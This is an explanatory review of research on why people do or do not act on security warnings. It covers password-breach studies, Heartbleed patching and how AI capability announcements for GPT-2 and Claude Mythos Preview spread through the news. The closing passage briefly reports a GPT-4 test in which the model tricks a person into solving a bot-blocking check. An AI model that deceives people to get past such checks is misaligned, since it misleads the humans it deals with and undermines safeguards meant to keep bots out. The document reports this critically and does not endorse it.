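After reading their version, 1,386 people said whether they intended to change the password. That figure leaves out 266 who had already changed it. Two weeks later, 1,175 of the 1,386 said whether they had changed it.

| What people saw | Intended to change the password | Reported changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 58.2% | 22.7% |
| Recommendation and threat appeal | 67.3% | 28.0% |
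| Recommendation and coping appeal | 62.9% | 27.3% |
| Recommendation and both appeals | 62.3% | 31.1% |

Zou and colleagues write that the threat appeal made people 1.48 times more likely to intend a change, and that both appeals together made them 1.54 times more likely to report one. These figures are odds ratios, so reading them as "times more likely" overstates the differences. Among people who saw both appeals, about 45 reported changing the password for every 100 who did not, compared with about 29 in the control group, which gives roughly the reported ratio. As a share of each group, 31.1% of people who saw both appeals reported a change, compared with 22.7% of the control group. That is 1.37 times as many, or about eight more people in every hundred. The threat appeal alone increased the number who intended a change by nine in every hundred.

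The evidence for even these gains is thin. When the researchers compared all four groups at once, they found no significant difference in intentions (*p* = .11) or in reported changes (*p* = .15). They then compared each treatment with the control group, as they had planned before collecting data. Two of the six comparisons were significant, both at *p* = .02, but neither would have stayed significant after a simple correction for making six comparisons. The three treatments did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Adding a few lines to a bare recommendation probably gets a few more people to act, but a company can't tell from this experiment which lines to add.

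The researchers also measured the beliefs the messages were meant to change. People who read the threat appeal felt more susceptible, as intended. They were also more confident that a new password would help, although the threat appeal did not discuss the remedy. Perhaps the remedy made more sense once they understood how criminals use a stolen password. The coping appeal, which said that the change was quick and easy, was less successful. People who read it were no more confident that they could make the change, and thought it no less trouble, than people who had not.

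### Why most people who meant to act did not

Across the four groups, 63% of people intended to change the password but only 27% reported changing it. This gap is about four times the biggest difference between any two messages. A company that tested these messages by asking readers what they intended to do would have chosen the threat appeal on its own and expected more than twice as many people to act as actually did.

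Zou and colleagues sorted the reasons people wrote for not changing the password, whether or not they had meant to. The most common reason, given 471 times, was that the person no longer used the account. Another 321 people thought they had no account with the site, and 166 said the account held nothing sensitive. Eighty-six people had tried and failed because the site did not recognise their e-mail address, the site was down, or the reset e-mail never came. One participant had been ill and then had to work three twelve-hour shifts in a row. Fatalism was not among the five most common reasons, although the researchers did not set out to measure it.

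Some people protected themselves in other ways after learning of the breach. In the researchers' survey, 89 said they had deleted the account and 171 said they had changed passwords on other sites, although some of them had also changed the breached password.

People who knew they had used the breached password elsewhere had the most to lose. Their odds of intending to change it were three times those of people who had not reused it, but their odds of reporting that they had changed it were almost the same (odds ratio 0.97). Most people who changed the password did so at once, and the average time taken was a day and a half. Zou and colleagues infer that those who forget will probably leave the password unchanged unless somebody reminds them.

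Even the 27% may be too high, because it relies on what people said they had done. The researchers offered a dollar to anyone who uploaded a screenshot of the e-mail confirming the change, and only 77 of the 319 people who reported a change did so. Many said they could not find the e-mail.

Other security researchers found that effort helps explain the gap. Zou and colleagues cite a study by Crossler and colleagues in which time and inconvenience strongly deterred employees from fully following the rules for using their own devices at work. They also cite an experiment by Story and colleagues, who encouraged people to use secure mobile payments and checked on them a week later. Messages based on protection motivation theory helped people carry out their intentions, and so did prompts to plan when and how they would act. A company could add such a prompt at little cost by asking readers to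 pick a day to install an update.

Participants voiced no distrust of Have I Been Pwned, and Zou and colleagues suggest that its non-profit nature may be the reason. Participants were warier of the breached companies.

### Instructions in a mock shop

Instructions mattered much more in an experiment that recorded what people did instead of asking them. Van Bavel, Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues (2019), in *Using protection motivation theory in the design of nudges*, studied 2,024 internet users in Germany, Sweden, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. The details are in an earlier report for the European Commission, *Nudging Online Security Behaviour with Warning Messages* (van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego, 2016), where the four corresponding groups also total 2,024 people.

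Participants bought desktop wallpaper in a mock online shop. Before they started, a pop-up message told them to "navigate safely". The control group saw only this message. A second version added advice that they could easily reduce the chance of a cyberattack by choosing secure connections, logging out and using strong passwords, such as ones that mix capitals, numbers and symbols. A third version instead added the threat that their personal data could be compromised or that they could put a virus on their computer. A fourth included both the advice and the threat.

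The safe choices took some effort or money. To get a secure connection, participants had to type a twelve-character code and wait a minute. They could download the wallpaper free from an unsecured vendor or buy it for €2 from one with a trust badge. Part of their participation fee also depended on how safely they behaved.

| Behaviour | "Navigate safely" only | With instructions | With threat | With both |
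|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the secure connection | 83% | 87% | 87% | 86% |
| Paid the trusted vendor | 52% | 63% | 67% | 68% |
| Password strength, out of 6 | 3.03 | 3.44 | 3.08 | 3.51 |
| Logged out | 18% | 36% | 18% | 32% |

The instructions doubled the share of people who logged out, while the threat left it unchanged. On a combined score from 0 to 1, the control group averaged 0.51, the threat group 0.56, and each group that received instructions 0.61. Van Bavel and colleagues concluded that instructions alone worked as well as instructions with a threat, and better than a threat alone.

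The threat clearly helped only with the choice of vendor, where the safe option was on the screen with a badge beside it, so a worried shopper could see what to do. Nothing on the screen showed what a strong password looks like, and the page after payment led to a questionnaire with no prompt to log out. It seems that a threat can push people towards a precaution they can already see, but that they need instructions for one they don't know about or wouldn't think of.

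The threat may have had a larger effect than the table shows. After seeing it, 66.2% of people left the experiment without finishing, compared with 62.1% in the control group. Van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego suspect that the message scared off the most cautious participants, which would make the threat look less effective among those who stayed. In Witte's model, leaving could be a form of fear control. But leaving an unfamiliar website that has just mentioned a virus is also a sensible precaution, and the records cannot show why people left.

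Instructions probably did less in Zou and colleagues' experiment than in the mock shop because most adults already know how to change a password, and instructions can't help someone who has no account or never receives the reset e-mail. People in the mock shop didn't face those obstacles. Neither experiment tested a task as hard as replacing an organisation's encryption, where instructions might help more.

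### Vague warnings and invisible attacks

A company that withholds its findings has to be vaguer than Zou and colleagues, who could name the breached site and explain how criminals use stolen passwords. Schuetz, Lowry and colleagues (2020) compared vague and specific warnings in *The Effectiveness of Abstract Versus Concrete Fear Appeals in Information Security*. They drew on construal-level theory, according to which people think about distant things abstractly and nearby things concretely. Abstract wording may therefore make a danger feel remote.

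In three experiments, concrete fear appeals worked better than abstract ones. They also increased the number of people who complied, which is stronger evidence than a change in intentions. Employees reported more fear and more motivation to protect themselves than private individuals did. The researchers had expected the opposite, since a threat to an employer's data is not obviously a threat to the employee.

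A company that keeps the product and the attack secret can still say specifically who should act, what they should do and by when. Precise instructions may make up for a vague description of the danger, though this is uncertain. Some evidence comes from the mock shop, where instructions worked with no description of the danger beyond the word "cyberattack".

People may also respond less to warnings about attacks they would never see. *Using susceptibility claims to motivate behaviour change in IT security*, a 2021 study by Jensen, Durcikova and Wright summarised in *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), compared phishing, in which the victim sees a fraudulent e-mail, with password cracking, which happens out of sight. Telling people that they were susceptible led them to avoid phishing but had no effect on their precautions against password cracking. It did not change their intentions about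 either threat, so a questionnaire about intentions would have missed the effect on phishing. If the pattern holds more widely, it will be harder to get people to act on a warning about broken encryption, because they will not usually notice that an attacker has decrypted their messages.

Warnings can also be made concrete with numbers, which can stress either how bad the harm is or how likely it is. In van Bavel and Rodríguez-Priego's experiment, one further group read that 1 in 10 people who did not navigate safely would suffer an attack and lose 90% of their points, which counted towards their fee. Another read that 9 in 10 would lose 10%. The average loss is the same, and the two groups did not differ significantly on any of the four behaviours. The stakes were tiny, though, so the result is weak evidence of how people would weigh a small chance of losing their savings.

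### Why surveys favour confidence more than experiments do

Two meta-analyses of security research seem to suggest that companies should assure people that they can cope with threats. *A Test of Protection Motivation Theory in the Information Security Literature* (Mou, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) combined 92 studies and found that response efficacy and self-efficacy had the largest average effects on security behaviour. The evidence for susceptibility was mixed, and there was no support for response cost. *Examining the Differential Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Information Security Management* (Lowry, Moody and colleagues, 2023) drew on 383 studies and also found that efficacy was a better predictor than threat of people's motivation to protect themselves.

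Randomised experiments give little support to that advice. Bigsby and Albarracín, described earlier, found no detectable benefit from telling people they were able to act. In *Response-efficacy messages produce stronger passwords than self-efficacy messages … for now*, Simon, Watson and van Sintemaartensdijk (2025) asked 221 people to create passwords for three fictional accounts after reading that strong passwords work, that they were able to make one, or both. None of the messages improved the passwords. People who read only about their own ability created passwords with lower entropy, meaning they were easier to guess. Four weeks later, neither kind of message had a clear effect on what people did.

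The disagreement arises largely because the meta-analyses of security research rely mostly on surveys. In a typical survey, researchers ask people how confident they are and what they do or intend to do, then calculate how strongly the answers correlate. Confidence may make people act, but people who have already set up a password manager will also feel confident about password managers. People who are interested in computers may be both more confident and more careful. And someone who likes to appear conscientious may give high ratings to every question. Raising a person's confidence would change what they do only in the first case.

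Even if confidence does make people act, a message may fail to raise it, as the coping appeal in Zou and colleagues' experiment did.

Meissner, Wilke and Puikytė (2025), in *Can young people be persuaded to adopt secure behavior in cyberspace?*, found both patterns in the same group of people. They showed 1,193 Germans aged 14 to 21 text or video posts in the style of Instagram. Some posts only described identity theft, while others also recommended a password manager and explained why it works or how easy it is to use. A control group saw posts unrelated to security. Afterwards, everyone could click a link to a free password manager.

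The posts made no detectable difference. Intentions to take precautions were similarly high in all the groups, averaging 5.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, and only 60 people (5%) clicked on the link. But whichever post they had seen, young people were more likely to have strong intentions if they felt more able to protect themselves (an odds ratio of 1.62) or had more faith in the remedy (1.45), and less likely if they thought the remedy was more trouble (0.60). These results fit both a survey finding that self-efficacy matters and an experimental finding that messages about it don't work.

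The experiment made it hard for the messages to show an effect, because intentions were already so high that they had little room to rise, and each person saw a post only once. Clicks on the link are also an imperfect measure, since someone who already had a password manager had no reason to click.

Lowry and colleagues found that response costs "as currently measured" did not predict motivation, but the questionnaires may measure them badly. People who report that a precaution would be little trouble may not have tried it yet. Some of Zou and colleagues' participants discovered how much trouble it was to change a password only when the reset e-mail failed to arrive.

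In their meta-analysis, Lowry and colleagues also found that the rewards of carrying on as before, such as convenience, strongly reduced people's motivation to protect themselves and increased their motivation to fend off the message. They recommend measuring danger control and fear control side by side, which would also make fatalism easier to detect. In another meta-analysis, Mou and colleagues found that intentions matched behaviour most closely in workplaces and in studies of compliance with rules. Employers can set deadlines and check whether staff have met them, so an AI announcement that persuades an employer may lead to more action than one that persuades the same number of people at home.

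### Telling people what AI can do

Criminals use synthetic voices to impersonate relatives or bosses on the phone, and listeners tend to assume that a voice with a regional accent is human. Kirk (2026), in *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'*, ran two experiments, each asking 150 Scottish participants to judge whether voices were human or AI. In the first, participants who read that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects were less inclined to judge voices human. The second also tested a general warning about the risks of AI deception, which had a measurable effect only when combined with the information about what AI can do.

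This is the most favourable evidence here for announcing a dangerous capability. A plain statement of what AI could do changed people's judgements, while a call for caution did not. This finding also fits the results of Schuetz and colleagues, because the successful message named a specific ability and addressed a specific mistake that listeners were making.

But the listeners did not get better at telling the voices apart, according to *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, Abertay University's account of Kirk's work. They became more suspicious, which would protect them from some fraudulent calls but also make them doubt some real ones. Kirk measured judgements in a listening test, not whether people would hang up on a caller or ring a relative back on a known number. Listeners could also apply the message straight away to the voice they were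 hearing, whereas a warning about unnamed software gives readers nothing to check.

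## Field records: who follows security advice, and why many do not

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the warning and measured what people intended to do, or what they did in an arranged session. Other researchers have studied what people and organisations did after warnings about real breaches and software flaws. None of those warnings came from an AI company, but they recommended actions that an AI company might also recommend, so the results give a rough idea of how many people would follow such a company's advice.

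### After a password breach

*(How) Do people change their passwords after a breach?* (Bhagavatula, Bauer and Kapadia, 2020) used records from 249 volunteers who let a research project install logging software on their home computers. The software stored passwords in scrambled form, so the researchers could tell when one changed without reading it. In 2017 and 2018, 63 of the volunteers had an account on at least one of nine websites whose breaches became public. Twenty-one of them (33%) later changed their password on the site, but only eight (13%) did so within three months.

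The 33% probably overstates the response to the breaches, because people also change passwords for other reasons. The volunteers changed passwords 3,041 times across all websites in those two years. The three-month figure is a better guide, although with only 63 people the true share could be from about 7% to 23%. Bhagavatula and her colleagues also did not know who had received a notice from the breached company, so some volunteers may never have heard about the breaches.

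Forty-nine of the 63 had Yahoo accounts. Yahoo's breach affected every account, yet 31 of the 49 kept their old password. Nearly half of the 49 opened Yahoo mail at least once every four days, so inactive accounts cannot explain all of the unchanged passwords.

In May 2016 LinkedIn learned that someone had released data, stolen four years earlier, on more than 100 million members. It locked the affected accounts and e-mailed the owners, telling them they needed a new password. Huh, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *I'm too busy to reset my LinkedIn password*, surveyed 249 American users who could prove with a screenshot that they had received the e-mail. About 46% had reset their password, 48% had not, and the rest did not know. Half of those who reset it took 11.5 days or longer.

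The true share of people who reset their password may be somewhat higher. Huh and colleagues excluded 685 people who failed the screenshot checks, and people who had reset their password had to provide two screenshots instead of one, so they had more chances to fail. The people who did nothing were also safer than the figure suggests. LinkedIn had locked their accounts, so a thief with the old password would have needed to get into their e-mail as well.

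In a much larger study, *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting*, Google researchers Thomas, Pullman and colleagues (2019) released a Chrome extension that compared each login with more than four billion stolen username and password pairs. If it found a match, it told the user to change the password. Nearly 670,000 people installed it, and in four weeks it found 316,531 breached logins. Users changed the password after 26% of the warnings and clicked to ignore another 26%. They had done neither for the remaining 48% by the end of the study, though some had seen the warning only a few days earlier.

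| Study | Evidence | Warning | Changed the password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhagavatula and colleagues | Logged passwords of 63 account holders | Public news of the breach, perhaps also a notice | 13% within three months, 33% in all |
| Huh and colleagues | Survey of 249 LinkedIn users, with screenshots | E-mail, with the account locked until reset | 46% |
| Thomas and colleagues | Browser records of 316,531 warnings | Message on the screen at login | 26% of warnings, within four weeks |

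These figures measure different things, and people who install a security extension are probably more careful than average, but in each case fewer than half acted. The 27% who reported a change in Zou and colleagues' experiment fit the same pattern. All of these people could find out which account was at risk and what to do about it. People usually learn less than that from an announcement that an AI capability is being withheld.

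People who changed a breached password often kept the same or similar passwords on other sites. The 21 volunteers who changed theirs had an average of 30 similar passwords elsewhere. Fourteen of them changed some of those within a month, but only four each on average. Among the LinkedIn users who reset their password and had also used it on one to six other sites, 67% left it unchanged on all of those sites, where LinkedIn's lock did not protect their accounts.

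### After a famous software flaw

Organisations responded much faster to Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public on 7 April 2014. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and the flaw let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory. For *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues scanned the internet repeatedly to see who had fixed it. They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular websites were vulnerable at first. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 within two days.

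Progress among the million sites levelled off after about two weeks, and almost two months after the announcement 3% of the encrypted sites were still vulnerable. By then, operators had fixed roughly seven in eight of the vulnerable sites, or more if the higher estimate of the starting number is right. That is a far higher share than any of the password studies found. Operators could check whether a server was vulnerable, and the fix came out on the same day as the news.

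Site operators who were slow to install the fix mostly dealt with only the part of the problem that made the news, like the people who changed one password but not its copies. Attackers could have copied a site's secret key before the fix was installed, so operators also needed to replace the key and its certificate, which browsers use to confirm that a site is genuine. Among sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced the certificate within the next month, and 14% of those kept the old key, which made the new certificate useless.

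Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They contacted some operators earlier than others to compare the two groups. Operators who had received a notice fixed the flaw at a rate 47% higher than those who had not. If 20 in every hundred would have fixed it without a notice, about 29 would have done so with one. Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks by then, so at least some of the operators who had done nothing were able to act and had not resigned themselves to the danger, since they responded once they were told that their own server was affected.

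Heartbleed also shows how long such a secret may last. A Google employee found the flaw on 21 March, and Google fixed its own servers that day. A few other companies learned of it privately over the next two weeks. On 2 April a Finnish security firm, Codenomicon, found the same flaw independently. Other affected suppliers, including Cisco, learned of it only from the public announcement. The researchers found attempts to exploit the flaw less than 24 hours after the announcement and none before it, although they had traffic records from only four sites.

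### Patching speed in 2025 and 2026

Few flaws get as much attention as Heartbleed, so the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, is a better guide to ordinary practice. It lists flaws that attackers are already using, and the telecommunications company Verizon reports each year on how quickly organisations fix them. According to CyberScoop, Verizon's 2026 report covered more than 13,000 organisations. They fully fixed only 26% of the listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, and the median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

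Organisations completely fixed only about a quarter of the flaws, so the 43 days presumably describes only those. The other 74% include flaws that an organisation had repaired on most of its machines but not all, so organisations did not ignore all of them.

The fall in the share of these flaws that were fixed, from 38% to 26%, does not necessarily mean that organisations made less effort. The median organisation had 11 to fix in the earlier year, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* puts the increase since then at roughly 50%. As a rough calculation, 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 or 17 are both about four, so the typical organisation may have fixed as many flaws as before. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes defenders as working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's company, Qualys, supplied Verizon with more than a billion records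 of fixes, but it has a commercial interest because it sells software for managing such flaws.

Organisations seem to do better with some of their most exposed equipment. According to SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances*, the 2025 report found that organisations had fully patched barely half of the exploited flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet. The median time to patch was 32 days, whereas attackers had started trying to exploit Heartbleed within one day of its disclosure.

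The 2026 report covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Its data therefore predate the AI announcements of 2026 and cannot show whether those announcements made anyone patch faster. But if organisations are limited by how many fixes their staff can install, a warning that more flaws are coming will not help much unless it also brings more staff or easier fixes.

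### "It won't happen to me"

The LinkedIn users who had not reset their passwords most often said they were busy, rarely used the site or did not want to. Many also said the risk did not concern them, and few blamed difficult instructions. Being busy is an easy excuse to give a researcher, but it also suggests that resetting the password seemed less important to them than other things they were doing.

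In *The Social and Psychological Impact of Cyber-Attacks*, Bada and Nurse (2019) concluded from earlier research that people generally do not see cyberattacks as a threat to themselves, and that those who see the threat believe they can do very little to prevent an attack. People react more to the effects of an attack, such as a power cut, than to the attack itself. Bada and Nurse also cite a 2010 survey by the security company Symantec in which over a quarter of adults expected someone to defraud them online, but only about half said they would change their behaviour if they became victims.

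How much people value an account seems to have only a modest effect on whether they ignore a warning about it. Users of the Chrome extension clicked to ignore 14% of warnings about e-mail and messaging sites, 19% about financial sites and 27% about entertainment sites, which is the order one would expect if people protect what they value. The rate was much higher only for adult sites, at 39%, and Thomas and colleagues suspect that some of those users clicked to ignore the warning so that the site's name would disappear from the extension's list.

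### Advice without a usable step

Someone who takes a warning seriously still needs to know what to do. In their review of awareness campaigns, Bada and colleagues argue that people have to accept that the information concerns them, understand how to respond, and be willing to do so despite other demands on their attention. In their view, many campaigns only provide information, often so much and so complicated that people feel fear and despair. They recommend a few simple, consistent rules.

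Bada and colleagues describe two British campaigns. Get Safe Online offers a large collection of information and leaves people to work out which parts apply to them. Cyber Streetwise asked businesses to do five things, including using strong passwords, installing antivirus software and applying updates as soon as they are available. By their reasoning, the short list should work better, but they did not measure whether either campaign changed what people did, and they note that this is hard to measure for the general public.

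For *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) collected 1,264 online documents about security and privacy, using searches that ordinary people suggested and websites that experts and librarians recommended. A third of the documents (421) contained no advice that a reader could act on. Some of these were news stories or help pages, which may not have been meant as advice, but a worried person searching for help would still have found them.

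Members of the public thought most of the 374 different pieces of advice in the other documents were fairly practical, and rated only 49 as very hard to act on in some respect. One of the 49, "apply the highest level of security that's practical", does not tell the reader to do anything in particular. Yet all three experts who assessed it thought it would help, and their median estimate was that it would halve a user's risk.

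### Too much advice, and no order of importance

Most of the documents that gave advice offered usable steps, but together they offered too many. Redmiles and colleagues asked 41 security professionals to assess the 374 pieces of advice. The professionals judged 89% of them effective and placed 118 among the top five things they would tell people to do. Members of the public placed 146 among the top three things they should do, and their priorities had little or nothing in common with the experts'.

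This probably exaggerates the disagreement among experts. Each assessed about 38 pieces of advice on average and never saw the whole list, so an expert could easily give a top place to advice that would not have earned one in a full ranking. But the experts also endorsed outdated advice. All three who assessed the advice to keep a password unless someone has compromised it called it harmful, though it matched the latest American government standard.

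The American government alone offered 205 pieces of advice. If each took a minute a day, following them all would take nearly three and a half hours. Redmiles and colleagues argue that people have a limited budget of effort for security and that long, unranked lists use it up on whatever they happen to read. They want experts to measure which actions reduce harm and recommend only the few that matter most. (Interviews about security fatigue, the weariness that constant demands can cause, come up in a later section.)

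Ranking alone may not be enough, because CISA's catalogue already gives organisations a selective list of flaws to fix, and they still fully fixed only a quarter of them. Individuals have no comparable list, and an AI company that tells the public to "stay vigilant" gives people one more thing to do without saying what it should replace.

### When ignoring advice makes sense

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, offers a less flattering explanation for the people who give advice. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that users who reject security advice are often right to, because following it would cost them more than the attacks do. Everybody who follows the advice pays for it in time and effort, often every day. The benefit goes only to the few who would otherwise have become victims. By this reasoning, advice is worth following only if

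cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Herley applied this test to the advice to inspect web addresses for signs of phishing. He estimated that 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year and assumed that each victim spent ten hours sorting out the damage. That averages 2.22 minutes per user per year. Inspecting addresses for one minute a day takes 365 minutes a year, so following the advice would take about 164 times as much time as users lose to phishing, even if it stopped every attack.

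He did not think financial losses changed the result much. American banks generally refunded stolen money, and he put total phishing losses in the United States at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each adult online. He had no good figures for many other attacks, which was part of his complaint. He argued that experts could not show that people who followed their advice fared any better.

A made-up example shows what the test implies for a new warning. Suppose a person has a 1% chance each year of an attack that would take 20 hours to recover from, and a precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves an average of 0.5% of 20 hours, or 6 minutes, a year. If the chance of an attack triples, it saves 18 minutes a year.

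| Illustrative precaution | Time it takes in the first year | Time it saves at 1% risk | Time it saves at 3% risk | Worth doing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking for signs of attack, one minute a day | 365 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | No, at either risk |
| Switching on automatic updates once | 2 minutes | 6 minutes | 18 minutes | Yes, at either risk |

Tripling the danger changes neither answer, because it would matter only for a precaution that takes between 6 and 18 minutes a year. The daily check would be worthwhile only if the yearly chance of an attack reached about 61%. A company that wants people to act may therefore gain more by recommending a quick precaution than by convincing them that the danger has grown.

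Herley also explains why warnings about the worst case can fail to persuade. If a fraction *p* of users fall victim to an attack, the average harm to a victim is 1/*p* times the average across all users. For phishing, Herley puts *p* at 0.37%, so a victim suffers about 270 times the average harm. Experts describe the harm to victims, but most users know from experience that they have suffered little or none. Herley warns that when experts exaggerate all dangers, they "simply train users to ignore" them.

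Herley's argument fits some of the field records better than others. Replacing 30 similar passwords at three minutes each would take an hour and a half, so it isn't surprising that people changed only a few. But changing one breached password takes minutes, and the warning goes only to people at risk. Herley favours this kind of advice. Thomas and colleagues cite earlier work in which people whose current password had leaked were ten times as likely as other users to lose control of their account. Many people who left such a password in place on an account they valued were probably making a mistake, or had never got round to changing it.

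### Replies to Herley

One reply is that careless users also harm other people. Criminals can use a hijacked account to impersonate its owner or to send malicious software to the owner's contacts. People who count only their own time will ignore this harm, so advice can benefit everyone as a group and still take each person more time than it saves them. In the illustrative example, however, adding 20 hours of harm to other people would only double the benefit, from 6 minutes to 12, still far too little to justify a minute a day. The reply is much stronger for organisations, since a hospital that leaves a security flaw unfixed puts all of its patients' records at risk.

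Another reply is that victims can lose much more than time. A bank's refund does not recover private messages, and the LinkedIn users worried most about identity theft and stolen personal information. If a precaution halves a 1% risk, spending a minute a day on it becomes worthwhile once the loss is as bad as losing about 1,200 hours, or 30 working weeks. If the risk triples, about 400 hours is enough. Someone whose business depends on one computer could reasonably take much more trouble than Herley's average user. Many people will also pay more than the average loss to avoid a small chance of disaster, which is why they buy insurance.

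The most practical response is to protect people without relying on their choices. Bada and colleagues list default settings among nine main influences on behaviour, because people tend to leave settings as they find them. If a software maker switches on automatic updates before selling a device, the owner is protected without spending even two minutes on it. LinkedIn's lock similarly stopped thieves from using the stolen passwords on LinkedIn, whether or not members read the e-mail. Bhagavatula and colleagues want regulators to make companies force a password reset after every breach.

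Herley could accept all of this, because he objects to the effort that advice requires, and a good default requires almost none. But a default only handles what its designers planned for. After Heartbleed, an automatic update could repair OpenSSL, but on most sites somebody still had to replace the certificate and key by hand, and few of the slower operators did.

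## How announcements spread through media and marketing: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

LinkedIn e-mailed its members about the leaked passwords, and Google's extension showed its warning directly to the people at risk. Most people hear about a withheld AI capability less directly, through the news, a letter to their employer or an advertisement for security software. Whoever passes the message on decides what to keep. Advice such as "switch on automatic updates" may be the most likely to protect readers, but it is old and dull, so writers have little reason to repeat it.

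### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI released a version of GPT-2 less than a tenth the size of the full model. It was worried about fake news and spam, but it also called the decision an experiment and hoped to start a discussion about how researchers should publish such work. It also advised the public to be more sceptical of text they found online.

The Guardian's headline said the text generator "may be too dangerous to release". kuber.studio's *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026) quotes another report from that month mentioning OpenAI's "safety and security concerns". The quoted passage does not include the advice to be sceptical.

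OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. By then it had seen some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no strong evidence of misuse, and it acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Nobody can tell which, because nobody can observe what would have happened if OpenAI had released everything in February. According to TechFeed's summary, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes GPT-2 as an early case of a company declaring a model too risky and releasing it a few months later.

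### What Anthropic published on 7 April 2026

Anthropic published three documents about Claude Mythos Preview on the same day. The main announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations would use it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

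The announcement strongly conveyed the severity of the threat. Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such capabilities spread. The announcement also conveyed susceptibility fairly strongly, since almost anyone with a computer uses one of the affected operating systems. But it gave ordinary readers nothing to do. The statement that "we need to act now" was aimed at AI developers, software companies, researchers, open-source maintainers and governments. Anthropic left practical recommendations for organisations until later.

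Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an account of the model's abilities and safety tests, explains the decision more fully. Anthropic withheld the model largely because of its hacking skills. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require this, and Anthropic judged the risks it assessed under the policy, such as help with biological weapons, to be low. Someone who had heard only that the model was "too dangerous to release" could easily have imagined a worse danger.

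*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) sets out the technical evidence. The researchers put each program they tested on a machine cut off from the internet and asked the model to find a security flaw in it. Several copies of the model worked in parallel, each starting from a different file, and a final copy judged whether each reported flaw was real and important.

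In one test, the researchers gave Mythos Preview flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in Firefox and asked it to write working attacks. It succeeded 181 times, while Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's best generally available model, had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Carlini and colleagues add in a footnote that the attacks ran against a test version of the browser without its sandbox, the barrier that normally stops a successful attack from reaching the rest of the computer.

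The claim about thousands of serious flaws was partly an estimate. Professional reviewers had checked 198 of the model's reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model had. If the remaining reports were as reliable, they would include more than a thousand critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

Over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so Carlini and colleagues could not describe them without helping attackers. For some, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document and effectively unique to it. Once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the string and confirm that the company already had that document in April. This answers the suspicion that it might invent evidence afterwards. Until then, outsiders cannot judge what the document contains, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that it could be empty.

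Anthropic's advice comes near the end of its technical post, after thousands of words about memory errors. The company told defenders to search their own code with models already on sale, install updates faster, and plan for flaws in old, unsupported software. One recommendation, to turn on automatic updates wherever possible, would also suit ordinary people. This takes a couple of minutes and only has to be done once, so according to the evidence in earlier sections, it is the kind of advice people are most likely to follow. Anthropic left this recommendation out of the main announcement.

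### From the company's text to the news

Some early coverage was accurate. Quartz (2026) opened with the $100 million in credits and attributed the claims about the model's abilities to Anthropic ("the company says"). It also kept Anthropic's qualification that the most skilled human researchers were still better.

Other claims grew as they were repeated. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on a critic's blog, complains that the press kept repeating "thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system" and browser. (A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maker.) A hurried reader could take this to mean thousands in each. Anthropic's announcement makes that mistake easier, because it says at the top that the thousands "include" some in every major system but drops that qualification further down. The critic also points out that the system card doesn't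 give a count of the flaws.

The cost of the attacks changed more. Carlini and colleagues reported that a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total, and that the run that found a 27-year-old flaw cost under $50. They warned that the smaller figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody knows beforehand which run will succeed.

Triskele Labs, a security company, describes the media's version as "$50 to hack FreeBSD" and rightly objects that it leaves out the cost of the other runs. But Triskele Labs repeats the mistake of attributing the $50 to FreeBSD, when the figure was for a flaw in OpenBSD, a different operating system. The OpenBSD flaw lets an attacker crash a machine, while the FreeBSD flaw gives an attacker complete control of it, so the media's version paired the lower price with the more serious attack.

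Sometimes the company itself leaves out the crucial detail. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) traces a popular story about GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to OpenAI's own system card. In the story, the model tricks a person into solving an online test designed to keep out bots. OpenAI didn't mention the prompts and interventions from the humans running the experiment, so speakers who also leave them out are not exaggerating what OpenAI published.

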